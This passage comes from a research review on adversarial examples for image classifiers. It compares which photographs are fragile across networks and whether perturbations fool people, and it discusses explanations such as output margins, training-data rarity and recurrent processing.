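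A network might also mislabel a fragile photograph after any disturbance of the same size, even one that doesn't exploit a weakness the two networks share. This is unlikely to explain the Carlini and Wagner results, because the perturbations that transferred from ViT-L to ViT-B were much smaller than the Gaussian noise that Ozbulak and colleagues added. They had an average L2 size of only 2.6, while the noise had a standard deviation of 10 brightness steps, or an L2 size of about 15 for a whole photograph. The MI-FGSM perturbations that transferred averaged about 17, so that attack's high transfer rates are weaker evidence of a shared weakness.

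The table is less clear evidence of shared fragility, because Ozbulak and colleagues don't specify which network's probabilities they used for the ranking. If they used the target network's own probabilities, the gap may mainly show that each network is easy to fool on photographs to which it assigns low confidence, and a different tenth of the photographs could be fragile for each network. The transfer counts are better evidence because they cover all seven networks.

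Even the counts measure shared fragility only indirectly, because they would miss a photograph on which two networks are both fragile but need different perturbations. A rank correlation between the sizes of the minimal perturbations on the two networks would measure it directly. Carlini and colleagues came closer to such a test when they found that their rankings by adversarial distance stayed broadly the same across network designs. This also suggests that fragility is partly a property of the image.

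The choice of photographs can change an experiment's result. Across 10,000 random samples of photographs, the transfer rate for the same attack and networks varied by up to 12.5 percentage points.

### Images that resist attack

Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for images that are robust on several networks. They downloaded 1,000 photographs from Flickr for each ImageNet class and kept the 434,337 that DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 all labelled correctly. They attacked these with PGD at an ε of 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness steps. Only 15,554 photographs, or 3.6%, kept their correct label on all three networks. These photographs came from 604 of the 1,000 classes.

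Three networks were used to choose the robust photographs, so a fair test needs different networks. Under the same attack, VGG, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MnasNet labelled between 41% and 58% of a sample of the robust photographs correctly, but none of the photographs in a non-robust comparison set. VGG did almost as badly on random samples from ImageNet, with at most 0.7% correct. Robustness on the original three networks therefore carries over only partly to the other four, which still mislabelled about half of the robust photographs.

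Pestana and colleagues propose three scores to describe how robust a set of images is:

- The ARD score is the share of images that keep their label under a given attack at a stated ε.
- The AMP score is the smallest ε at which the attack changes the labels of more than a chosen share of the images. With the share set at 50%, it is roughly the median minimal perturbation.
- The ADF score is the share of images that a network labels correctly after an attack when a defence processes them first.

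Pestana and colleagues found that robust images tend to be "defense-friendly", meaning that they have a high ADF score. The evidence is clearest at an ε of 0.04, where the attack succeeds on nearly every image. Without a defence, the four networks labelled 6% to 11% of the robust photographs correctly and none of the others. ResUpNet, a defence that tries to restore an image's original brightness values, raised accuracy to more than 50% on the robust photographs but to at most 6% on the others. The networks were also more accurate on the robust photographs before the attack, but that difference was much too small to explain the gap in accuracy with the defence.

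A likely reason is that robust photographs start further from the decision boundary, so a defence needs to remove only part of the perturbation to restore the correct classification. However, the attacks targeted the undefended networks, and an attacker who accounted for the defence might be more successful.

The robust photographs also tend to have smoother textures, with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. A simple classifier using only texture statistics from each photograph's greyscale version could tell robust photographs from others 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pestana and colleagues did not test whether people recognise the smoother photographs faster.

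### Prediction depth

In the experiment by Mayo and colleagues, the photographs that people recognised slowly had a greater prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues, who introduced this measure, found that it is also related to ease of attack. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Run all the training images through a trained network and record the values that the network computes for each one at several layers.
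2. Run a new image through the network. At each of these layers, find the 30 training images with the most similar values, and take the most common label among them as that layer's vote.
3. Find the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final label. The position of that layer is the prediction depth.

Suppose the final label is "bird" and the votes, starting with the raw image as layer 0, are "airplane", "bird", "airplane", "bird", "bird" and "bird". The prediction depth is 3. The vote for "bird" at layer 1 doesn't count because the vote at layer 2 is "airplane".

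Baldock and colleagues trained 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results for each test image. Images with a smaller prediction depth tended to have larger output margins and larger adversarial input margins, their term for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. Prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with output margin and −0.69 with adversarial input margin.

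These two findings are not independent, because Baldock and colleagues used the linear estimate of the minimal perturbation for this comparison instead of running an attack. An image with a large output margin therefore tends to have a large estimated distance too. The margins also varied more among images with a small prediction depth, so a late decision is a more reliable sign of a small margin than an early decision is of a large one.

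Prediction depth seems to be partly a property of the image. An image's prediction depth was highly consistent between networks of the same design trained from different random starting points. It also agreed across designs, though more closely between two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, than between VGG16 and a network without convolutions. An image's prediction depth in one ResNet-18 also predicted how consistently 24 others labelled it.

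Measuring an image's depth or margin is no substitute for attacking it to find out whether it is robust. Pestana and colleagues found that many non-robust photographs had a larger gap between the top two class scores than many robust ones, and concluded that the gap is an unreliable sign of robustness. This is compatible with the correlations that Ozbulak and colleagues and Baldock and colleagues found, which show a trend with many exceptions.

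A network may also reach its prediction only in its later layers for an image that people find easy. Among the CIFAR-10 birds, Baldock and colleagues found that images of ostriches tended to have a large prediction depth when the network had not trained on them.

### Unaltered images that every network gets right or wrong

Networks also largely agree on which unaltered photographs are hard to classify. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) tested 11 very different networks, including CLIP, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, on ImageNet's validation set. They called 46.0% of the photographs "trivial" because at most one network mislabelled each, and 11.5% "impossible" because at most one labelled each correctly.

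The split was similar for 13 networks, mostly variants of ResNet-18, with an average accuracy of about 69%. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every photograph were equally difficult and the networks made their mistakes independently, all 13 would be right on only about 0.8% (0.69¹³). Wrong official labels account for only a small part of the "impossible" group. When Meding and colleagues removed both extreme groups, agreement between networks fell sharply, in many cases almost to chance, so success on the remaining photographs depends much more on the particular network.

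Meding and colleagues showed nine observers pairs of photographs, one that all the networks had labelled correctly and one that none had, and asked which would be easier for a network. The observers were right 81.4% of the time, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. This suggests that the images people judge to be difficult overlap with those that networks get wrong. But the observers were predicting a network's performance, and most of them knew about neural networks. The study did not measure how quickly or accurately they could name the objects.

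In a second experiment, eight observers described 300 photographs. Networks averaged 64% accuracy on photographs that the observers thought had a clear main category, and 37% on those without one. Accuracy was 61% when the objects were presented normally and 34% when they were presented very oddly. ImageNet accepts only one label per photograph, so a network can be marked wrong for naming another clearly visible object. Some "impossible" photographs may therefore be easy for people to recognise.

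Networks and people also differ in which classes they find easy. The classes on which a ResNet-18 was most accurate included the limpkin, a wading bird, and the earthstar, a fungus. Its ten worst classes included sunglasses, ladles and spatulas. Most people could name a spatula immediately but would not know what a limpkin is.

A photograph can be easy for every network to classify and still be easy to attack. All of Ozbulak and colleagues' 19,025 photographs were easy for their seven networks to classify, but the average number of successful attack transfers between networks ranged from under 5 to over 25. In Pestana and colleagues' collection, fewer than one in 25 of the photographs that three networks labelled correctly withstood attack on all three.

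### Newer networks and the missing comparison with people

More recent research on transfer mostly compares networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 adversarially trained networks, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and finds that perturbations computed on them transfer better than those computed on ordinary networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks on one defended system can work on others with similar defences. If defended networks share more weaknesses, they may also share more fragile images, but neither finding involves ranking images.

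Some weaknesses may still be specific to one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a group of networks to separate perturbations that exploit predictive patterns in the data from those that don't, which it treats as "bugs". An image that is easy to attack only because of a bug in one network won't necessarily be easy to attack on another.

A modern ranking would also need networks that are reasonably independent. ViT-B and ViT-L are two sizes of the same design, which may be why attacks transfer so often between them. Reznik and colleagues chose additional robust classifiers to test by taking the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench and excluding seven related to the networks they had attacked. The remaining 17 would be a good starting point for ranking images.

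No study appears to have compared a ranking of fragile images with viewing times, label disagreement or judged representativeness, but existing data would allow a first attempt. Ozbulak and colleagues have published statistics for each of their 19,025 photographs, which make up 38% of the ImageNet validation set. Viewing times are available for 2,356 photographs from the same set. If 38% of these are also among the 19,025, about 900 photographs already have both measures.

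The comparison would be limited because viewers saw tightly cropped photographs and the networks did not. Keeping only photographs that all seven networks label correctly would also remove many that people recognise slowly, leaving few of those in which the link should be easiest to see.

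## What people see in images made to fool classifiers

In the experiments described so far, people judged unaltered images and only classifiers were attacked. If people and classifiers failed for the same reasons, a perturbation computed to mislead a classifier should also mislead people, at least slightly. Several groups have tested this by showing people the altered images. The perturbations can influence people's judgements, most clearly when people see the image only briefly or when the attacked network is adversarially trained. But even robust classifiers' labels differ from people's on many images that people find easy to label.

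### Perturbed photographs seen for a moment

An early test is *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). Thirty-eight people saw ImageNet photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by ten scrambled masks, and pressed one of two buttons to name the object. Depending on the session, the choice was between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At such short exposures people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer can measurably lower their accuracy.

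Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled ten convolutional networks at once and hoped that these would transfer to people. They also added a first stage to the networks that blurs an image towards its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack would not depend on detail that people can't see. Each perturbation was visible on the screen and had an L-infinity size of 32 brightness steps out of 255, eight times the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests. The altered photographs also fooled two networks that were not used to compute the perturbations, with success rates between 57% and 89%.

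Any visible pattern might make a photograph harder to recognise, even if it doesn't exploit a weakness that people share with machines. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern is just as strong and has the same texture, but no longer lines up with the object. It pushed the two test networks to the wrong class on at most 1.5% of photographs.

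People were less accurate on the attacked photographs than on either the clean ones or those with a flipped perturbation. The difference between the attacked and flipped versions was significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Elsayed and colleagues show the average accuracies only in a chart, but their preprint, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), gives the number of people who did worse on the attacked photographs.

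| Choice | People | Did worse than on clean photographs | Did worse than on flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or cat | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the attack had no effect, about half the people in each row would do worse. Comparing attacked images with ones that have flipped perturbations is fairer than comparing them with clean photographs, and it shows a smaller effect. Over the three rows, people did worse on the attacked images in 61 of 91 cases (67%) when the comparison was with flipped perturbations, and in 69 (76%) when it was with clean photographs. The split for dogs and cats was 22 to 13, and 35 tosses of a fair coin would come out at least that uneven about one time in six. The perturbations seem to have a real but modest effect on average, and it doesn't show up in everyone.

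Another condition gives better evidence that the perturbations push people towards a particular class. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat", with a slightly larger limit of 40 brightness steps. People then had to choose between dog and cat, both of which were wrong, so poor image quality could not favour either answer. In all three groups, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. The bias was significant in their quick answers but not in their slow ones, which Elsayed and colleagues take as a sign that people were more confident when the perturbation worked.

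With more time to look, people could usually tell the true class. The evidence is thin, because Elsayed and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with long exposures. They report a follow-up survey of 13 people about one photograph of a spider, and otherwise invite readers to look at the pictures. When that photograph was shown briefly, four of the six people who saw the attacked version called it a snake, as did one of the four who saw the clean version. At least one image, a cat altered to look like a dog, still had a strong effect when people looked at it for longer.

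Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of viewing time. Feedback between areas of the brain, which takes time, may protect people from attacks. Or people may be vulnerable however long they look, but to perturbations that can't be found by attacking networks without such feedback. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The preprint also doesn't show whether the perturbations sway people mainly on photographs they recognise slowly. An exposure of 63 milliseconds is more than enough for a photograph with a minimum viewing time of 17 milliseconds, but too short for one that needs 100. If the perturbations worked mainly on the photographs that take longer to recognise, human difficulty would predict vulnerability in people as well as in machines. The preprint lists the photographs by file name, so another group could measure their viewing times.

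### Perturbations that work without a time limit

Later experiments removed the time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that had been perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value differed from the original by more than two brightness steps. This kind of direct comparison is sensitive enough to reveal a slight preference in people who would never mistake either picture for a cat. The result is therefore evidence that people and classifiers are sensitive to some of the same perturbations, but it gives little evidence that they make the same mistakes.

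Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found larger effects by attacking different networks. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), Gaziv and colleagues showed that perturbations with a small L2 norm can fool people on ImageNet photographs, and that perturbations made by attacking an adversarially trained network fool people more easily. Extra viewing time may not help people find the right answer.

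Adversarial training probably matters because it makes a network less responsive to the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks but that people ignore. To change the label the network gives, an attacker then has to alter something more substantial, such as an edge or a texture, and people are more likely to respond to that too. If so, whether an attack misleads people depends as much on the network it targets as on the photograph.

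### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can see why a machine made its mistake. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that another group had evolved by computer to make AlexNet return labels such as "pinwheel" and "bagel". For each pattern, people chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

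The other experiments varied the images and the options. For each experiment, Zhou and Firestone report the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance, and the share of images on which people did so.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 abstract patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
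| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 79% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| 8 patterns like television static | Which pattern fits a given label | 81% | 100% |
| 100 perturbed handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% |
| 106 rendered objects with altered textures | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% |

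These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it is. With 48 labels to choose from, a person guessing at random would match the machine on one of the 48 patterns on average. Zhou and Firestone appear to count any higher rate as above chance, so two matches (4%) would be enough, and about a quarter of people guessing at random would get at least two. The 88% in the third row is far more than a quarter, so people were not just guessing, but many of them may still have disagreed with the machine about most of the patterns. A more informative figure is that the machine's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance.

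Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) published a fuller criticism in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They reanalysed the data and ran five experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than Zhou and Firestone had suggested, and that it depended on which images and answer options the experimenter chose. People showed no agreement with the networks on fooling images made by some well-known methods.

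A narrower claim survives the criticism. For some images with visible structure, people can tell which of a few labels a network is likely to have given, which suggests that the image really contains some features of the wrong class. Zhou and Firestone claim little more than this about recognition. They think people probably could not name the network's label without options to choose from, and they compare the task to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, which nobody confuses with seeing a dog. They also doubt that people could find the gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a very faint perturbation.

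They argue that such faint perturbations are a poor basis for comparing how people and machines recognise objects. The eye may be unable to detect the change, which in some cases is too small to alter any pixel on a screen. People would then resist the attack because of the limits of their eyes, even if they and the network recognised objects the same way. This is a fair objection to treating every invisible perturbation as proof of a deep difference between people and networks, but it doesn't show that they are similar.

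The experiments are also weak evidence that people and classifiers fail in the same way, because no participant was fooled. People who saw a perturbed "4" still saw a 4, and the instructions made them choose a different answer. Elsayed and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were trying to name the object correctly, and the perturbation sometimes made them name the wrong one.

### When an attack changes the image for people

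Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, at the standard L-infinity ε of 8/255, which was a record at the time. They projected from earlier gains with network and training set size that no amount of further scaling would raise accuracy much above 90%. To find out why, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which their network failed.

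Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image and then the clean version, marking each answer as high or low confidence. On average they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions, and each was at least 21% less accurate. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked test images. This assumes people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network labelled correctly under attack, which the three did not judge. The estimate implies that their average accuracy on the other 2,629 attacked images was about 64%.

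The 90% estimate is close to the projected limit for networks, but little can be concluded from the match. If people got 97% of the other images right, the estimate would fall to about 88%. The estimate also comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study. The perturbations were computed to fool the network, so an attack designed for a person might fool people more often.

More than half of the errors came from the perturbations rather than from images that were already unclear. The same people were right on about 85% to 89% of the clean versions, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. Their error rate was 11% to 15% on the clean versions and 36% on the attacked ones. Everyone saw the clean version second and might have remembered the attacked one, which may have affected this comparison.

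The attack may have had most of its effect on images that were already slightly unclear. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it mislabelled about 630 of the 2,629 images, or 24%, even without a perturbation. Accurate networks tend to make such mistakes on images whose label people dispute. Bartoldson and colleagues don't break down their results by image, so it is unclear whether the attack misled people on these disputed images in particular.

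In this study, an attacked image is "invalid" if it no longer gives people a reasonable view of the labelled object. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, judged each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. GPT-4 got 44% right. In total, 727 of the images were invalid. On 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and on the others the object had become hard to make out. In one example, an attack on a picture of a horse led people to reject the label "horse".

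People and the network gave the same wrong answer on about 280 images. These images are the best evidence here that an attack can mislead both in the same way. People and the network may share a weakness, or the perturbation, at this size and on such tiny images, may have turned a picture of one animal into a passable picture of another, so that both were right about what they saw. Bartoldson and colleagues favour the second explanation and propose removing invalid images from the test, which would raise their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Elsayed and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, but could point out that people with enough time usually still saw the original class.

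CIFAR-10H could be used to connect these failures with human difficulty, because it covers the same test images. If people disagreed more about the clean versions of the 727 invalid images than about those of the other 1,902, attacks on disputed images would more easily fool people as well as the network. The analysis would need the list of invalid images but no new participants.

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

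If adversarial training makes networks respond to the same features as people, robust networks might also classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images that two robust classifiers label differently, so a person who labels such an image must disagree with at least one of them.

They did not start from photographs. They used BigGAN, a program that generates images from a list of numbers, and searched for numbers that gave the desired result. For two classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, the search made this quantity as small as possible:

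−log f(A | image) − log g(B | image)

Each term is close to zero only when the classifier is nearly certain of its assigned class. A target might be an image that one network labels "lion" and the other "race car". The eight classes were bird, frog, dog, lion and four kinds of vehicle, which gives 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of classifiers and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images.

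Sixty people took part online, and ten of them judged each image. They chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices at about chance level, 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, on images designed to make it disagree with another network. On the same images, each person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people largely agreed about what the images showed.

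The four classifiers' rates of agreement with people had to average 50%. On every image, exactly one of the two classifiers in a pair agrees with any given person, so their two rates add up to 100%, and every classifier took part in the same number of pairs. One classifier could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier with the same category boundaries as people and found that it would have scored 85.5% to 87.9% and lowered the others' scores, but none of the real classifiers scored close to that range.

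They also found that even when all ten people chose the same class, agreement with the four classifiers stayed between 45.3% and 54.5%. So none of the four matches people on clear images and fails only on confusing ones. But this result cannot show that all four are bad at clear images in general, because the images were chosen so that one classifier in each pair had to be wrong.

This selection makes the experiment a severe test. Suppose two classifiers agree with people on 99% of ordinary photographs. A search over millions of possible images can still find a thousand on which the classifiers disagree, and ordinary photographs may contain hardly any like them. The test shows that the boundaries differ and gives examples of where, but it can't show how often the difference matters in practice. A random sample of photographs could miss the difference, because two classifiers with quite different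 boundaries might give the same answers on nearly all of them.

Classifiers did better when the search had not targeted them. On images made to divide the other networks, the four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of judgements, so much of the failure was specific to the network under attack. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had no role in making the images, and these agreed with people on 67.3% of judgements on average. Two people agreed with each other on 81.3%.

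The gap of 14 percentage points is better evidence of a general difference than the results near 50%, but the choice of images probably widened it. Experimenters searched for images that divide robust classifiers, and the 17 classifiers are also robust, but nobody searched for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have weaknesses of their own, which would stay hidden because an experimenter can't run this kind of search on a person.

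The 17 classifiers agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, at 67.2%. If they all processed these images in one shared way that differed from people's, they should have agreed with each other more than with people. This is compatible with evidence that some photographs are fragile for many networks at once, because an image can be close to a decision boundary in every network and still fall on different sides of it in different networks.

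More robust classifiers did not agree better with people. Among the 17 classifiers, the correlations of the two agreement measures with size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With so few classifiers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. There is also reason to expect little connection between robustness and agreement, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. The generated images can lie well outside that distance, where the training does not directly determine the position of the boundary.

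All of this concerns where the boundaries lie. Reznik and colleagues did not measure how large a perturbation any image needs. Their result weakens the case that people and robust networks fail for the same reasons, but it does not affect the finding that photographs people recognise slowly tend to be easier to attack. Two systems could have different boundaries and still have difficulty with the same photographs.

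### Human-like networks and robustness

Another approach is to test whether more human-like networks resist attacks better. Hoak, Li and McDaniel did this with 144 ImageNet networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They took scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public library of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour, and measure their performance on standard tasks. The behavioural tests include whether a network makes mistakes on the same distorted pictures as people do. They then measured each network's accuracy under AutoAttack at three small L-infinity limits.

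The table gives the share of the variation in robust accuracy between networks that each average score explains.

| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on standard tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

Similarity to human behaviour explains about 6% of the variation under the weakest attack and almost none under the two stronger ones. Even the strongest attack has a limit of 1/255, a quarter of the usual 4/255. Hoak and colleagues chose low limits because most of the networks would score close to zero at 4/255.

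Some individual tests correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Networks that rely more on an object's shape than on its texture, as people do, tended to be more robust, and so did networks whose responses to texture resemble recordings from the visual cortex. These results are only leads, because 105 tests at three attack strengths give 315 correlations, and about 16 of those would look significant by chance even if none were real. Many of the behavioural tests correlated negatively with robustness at the two stronger attacks.

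The choice of networks may also have affected the result. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. Earlier studies reported that such networks were unusually robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect those studies overestimated the networks' robustness, since a network can seem robust when its design only hides the gradient from the attacker.

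Even if the relationship is weak across networks, the photographs that people find hard could still be the easiest to attack within each of the 144 networks, whether that network is robust or fragile overall. The averages in the table don't test this, because they reduce each network to a single data point.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that attackers need larger perturbations to fool more accurate ImageNet networks. However, the perturbations that fool these networks fall less on the parts of an image that people rely on to recognise the object.

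## What could explain the link, and what it does not show

Mayo and colleagues found that photographs people recognise slowly need smaller perturbations to fool a classifier, but they did not test why. Hard photographs may be rare in the training data, carry less information about the object, or need more processing than an ordinary network can give them. They may also have small output margins, which describe how a network responds to a photograph and could result from any of the other three. More than one of these explanations can be true.

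### Small output margins

An attack succeeds once it has reduced the output margin to zero, so a photograph with a small margin needs a smaller perturbation. On this explanation, human difficulty matters only because networks tend to have small margins on the photographs that people find hard. If so, a hard photograph and an easy one with the same margin should, on average, need equally large perturbations.

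Separate experiments support each step. Singh and Pakrashi found that networks tend to be less certain about images that people disagree about. Ozbulak and colleagues found that photographs with smaller output margins tend to need smaller perturbations.

The correlation Ozbulak and colleagues found accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the variation in perturbation size. Some of the rest is noise in the attack, and some comes from how steeply the margin falls as the image changes. Handwritten 1s, for example, are easy to attack although networks classify them with high confidence. Hard photographs could therefore be easier to attack for a reason the margin doesn't capture.

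### Does human difficulty add anything to confidence?

A partial correlation would help to answer this. It estimates how strongly two quantities are related among images that are equal on a third. Let D be human difficulty, A ease of attack and C low confidence, meaning a small output margin. If r(D,A) is the ordinary correlation between difficulty and ease of attack, and likewise for the other pairs, the correlation between D and A with C held constant is

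r(D,A | C) = (r(D,A) − r(D,C) × r(A,C)) / √((1 − r(D,C)²) × (1 − r(A,C)²))

Suppose that difficulty has a correlation of 0.30 with ease of attack and 0.40 with low confidence, and that low confidence has a correlation of 0.70 with ease of attack (all invented figures). Then

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.49)) = 0.02 / 0.65 = 0.03

Almost nothing is left of the original correlation of 0.30. Someone who already knew the network's margins would learn very little more from timing viewers about how easy images are to attack. If the original correlation were 0.45 instead, the result would be 0.26, and human difficulty would add useful information.

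Hard photographs could be easier to attack even if the partial correlation, controlling for the network's margin, were near zero. For example, poor light might both slow people down and reduce the margin. The near-zero result would then show only that the margin accounts for the link.

The result depends on what is held constant. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient gives an estimate of the minimal perturbation, so controlling for that ratio would remove most of what the test is meant to explain. A poor measure of confidence would instead control for too little. If researchers measured confidence on a different network than the one they attacked, its correlations with difficulty and ease of attack might fall from 0.40 and 0.70 to 0.32 and 0.56. The partial correlation between difficulty and ease of attack would then be 0.15, even though difficulty adds almost nothing once confidence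 is measured on the attacked network.

No study appears to have run this control. Mayo and colleagues predicted viewing time from perturbation size, the c-score and prediction depth together, but left out the output margin. *L-WISE* comes closest. It finds that the logit for the correct class predicts people's mistakes better than perturbation size does, but this doesn't show whether human difficulty predicts ease of attack among images with the same logit. The 2,815 photographs that Mayo and colleagues attacked successfully would be enough for the test, because a partial correlation across them would have a standard error of about 0.02, making 0.26 easy to tell from 0.03.

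### Rarity in the training data

The link may arise because some views of objects are rare both in training sets and in people's experience. If nearly all of a network's training photographs of chairs show them from the front, it has few chances to learn what a chair looks like from below. If rarity does explain the link, adding photographs similar to a hard one to the training set should make the hard one more difficult to attack, but people would still take just as long to recognise it.

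Unfamiliar images cause networks to make mistakes. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews an experiment in which most networks fell from 70–80% accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs to below 20% on objects seen from slightly unusual viewpoints. The experimenters had searched for viewpoints likely to cause errors. In another experiment, people still recognised 50% to 60% of objects through visual noise so strong that networks performed at chance among 16 classes. Networks trained on noisy images became better than people at handling that kind of noise, but improved little or not at all on other kinds.

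These mistakes were on images without adversarial perturbations. They mostly show that things rare in ImageNet can be hard for networks but not for people, who may see them often. The unusual viewpoints, for instance, gave people no trouble, at least in the published examples. Similarly, ResNet-50 does much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but people do not.

Rarity in a network's training data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people find a photograph hard, but it could still reduce the network's margin on some of the photographs people find hard. Researchers could test this by retraining a network with extra photographs like the hard ones and measuring the minimal perturbations again.

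### Less information about the object

Some images may be hard for both people and networks because they contain less information about the object, for instance when something blocks part of it or poor light hides its details. If so, people and networks should have trouble with the same kinds of damage, and covering part of an object should both increase the viewing time people need to recognise it and reduce the perturbation needed to change the network's label.

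The first prediction has good support. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared people with 15 networks under 17 conditions. In one condition, the object was on a plain grey background. In the others, it was in front of clutter or partly hidden, or had its coarse or fine detail scrambled. People saw each image for 50 milliseconds. Across the conditions, the correlation between a network's accuracy and people's was generally above 0.65, and it was 0.85 for VGG16.

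The agreement had exceptions. Networks did unexpectedly badly when many small blobs covered 80% of the object, and unexpectedly well when a screen with many small holes hid the same share. Because the agreement is over 17 averages, we can infer little from it about which individual photographs are hard.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation. People in Mayo and colleagues' laboratory study were almost always right about even the hardest photographs after 10 seconds, so those photographs contained enough information to name the object. But they may have had less information to spare than easier ones.

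Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, studied an extreme case, using ten greyscale fragments of objects, each so small that slightly reducing its size or resolution would make it unrecognisable. When a mask followed the fragment, students recognised 18% at an exposure of 200 milliseconds, 45% at half a second and 60% at two seconds. With unlimited time, they recognised 69%. Slightly larger fragments were much easier, but only with enough viewing time. Students recognised 93% of them with unlimited viewing and 34% at 200 milliseconds with a mask. They recognised 99% of complete objects at 200 milliseconds.

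Benoni and colleagues point out that a complete object contains redundant information, because several of its regions are each enough to identify it. This redundancy might also protect a classifier, since an attacker would have to weaken several cues instead of one. Nobody appears to have tested this by covering more and more of an object and measuring the minimal perturbation at each stage.

### Extra processing time

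Most image classifiers are feedforward networks, in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers, so a difficult photograph gets no more processing than an easy one. The brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier stages or within the same stage, so it can keep processing an image.

On this explanation, hard photographs are those that cannot be recognised reliably in a single pass of processing. People recognise them by taking longer, but a feedforward network has only one pass, so it classifies them on weak evidence and with a small margin. Giving a network more processing should therefore make hard photographs more difficult to attack, with less effect on easy ones.

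Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for images that need this extra processing. They compared AlexNet with people and monkeys on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. Kar and colleagues picked out 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" images, on which the two did about equally well.

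They then recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area late in the brain's pathway for recognising objects. For each image, they worked out how soon a simple classifier could use this activity to identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 milliseconds after the image appeared for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images. The neurons began responding to both groups equally early, so a late start can't explain the delay. A mask also impaired recognition of challenge images more than control images at exposures of up to 167 milliseconds, but not at 267.

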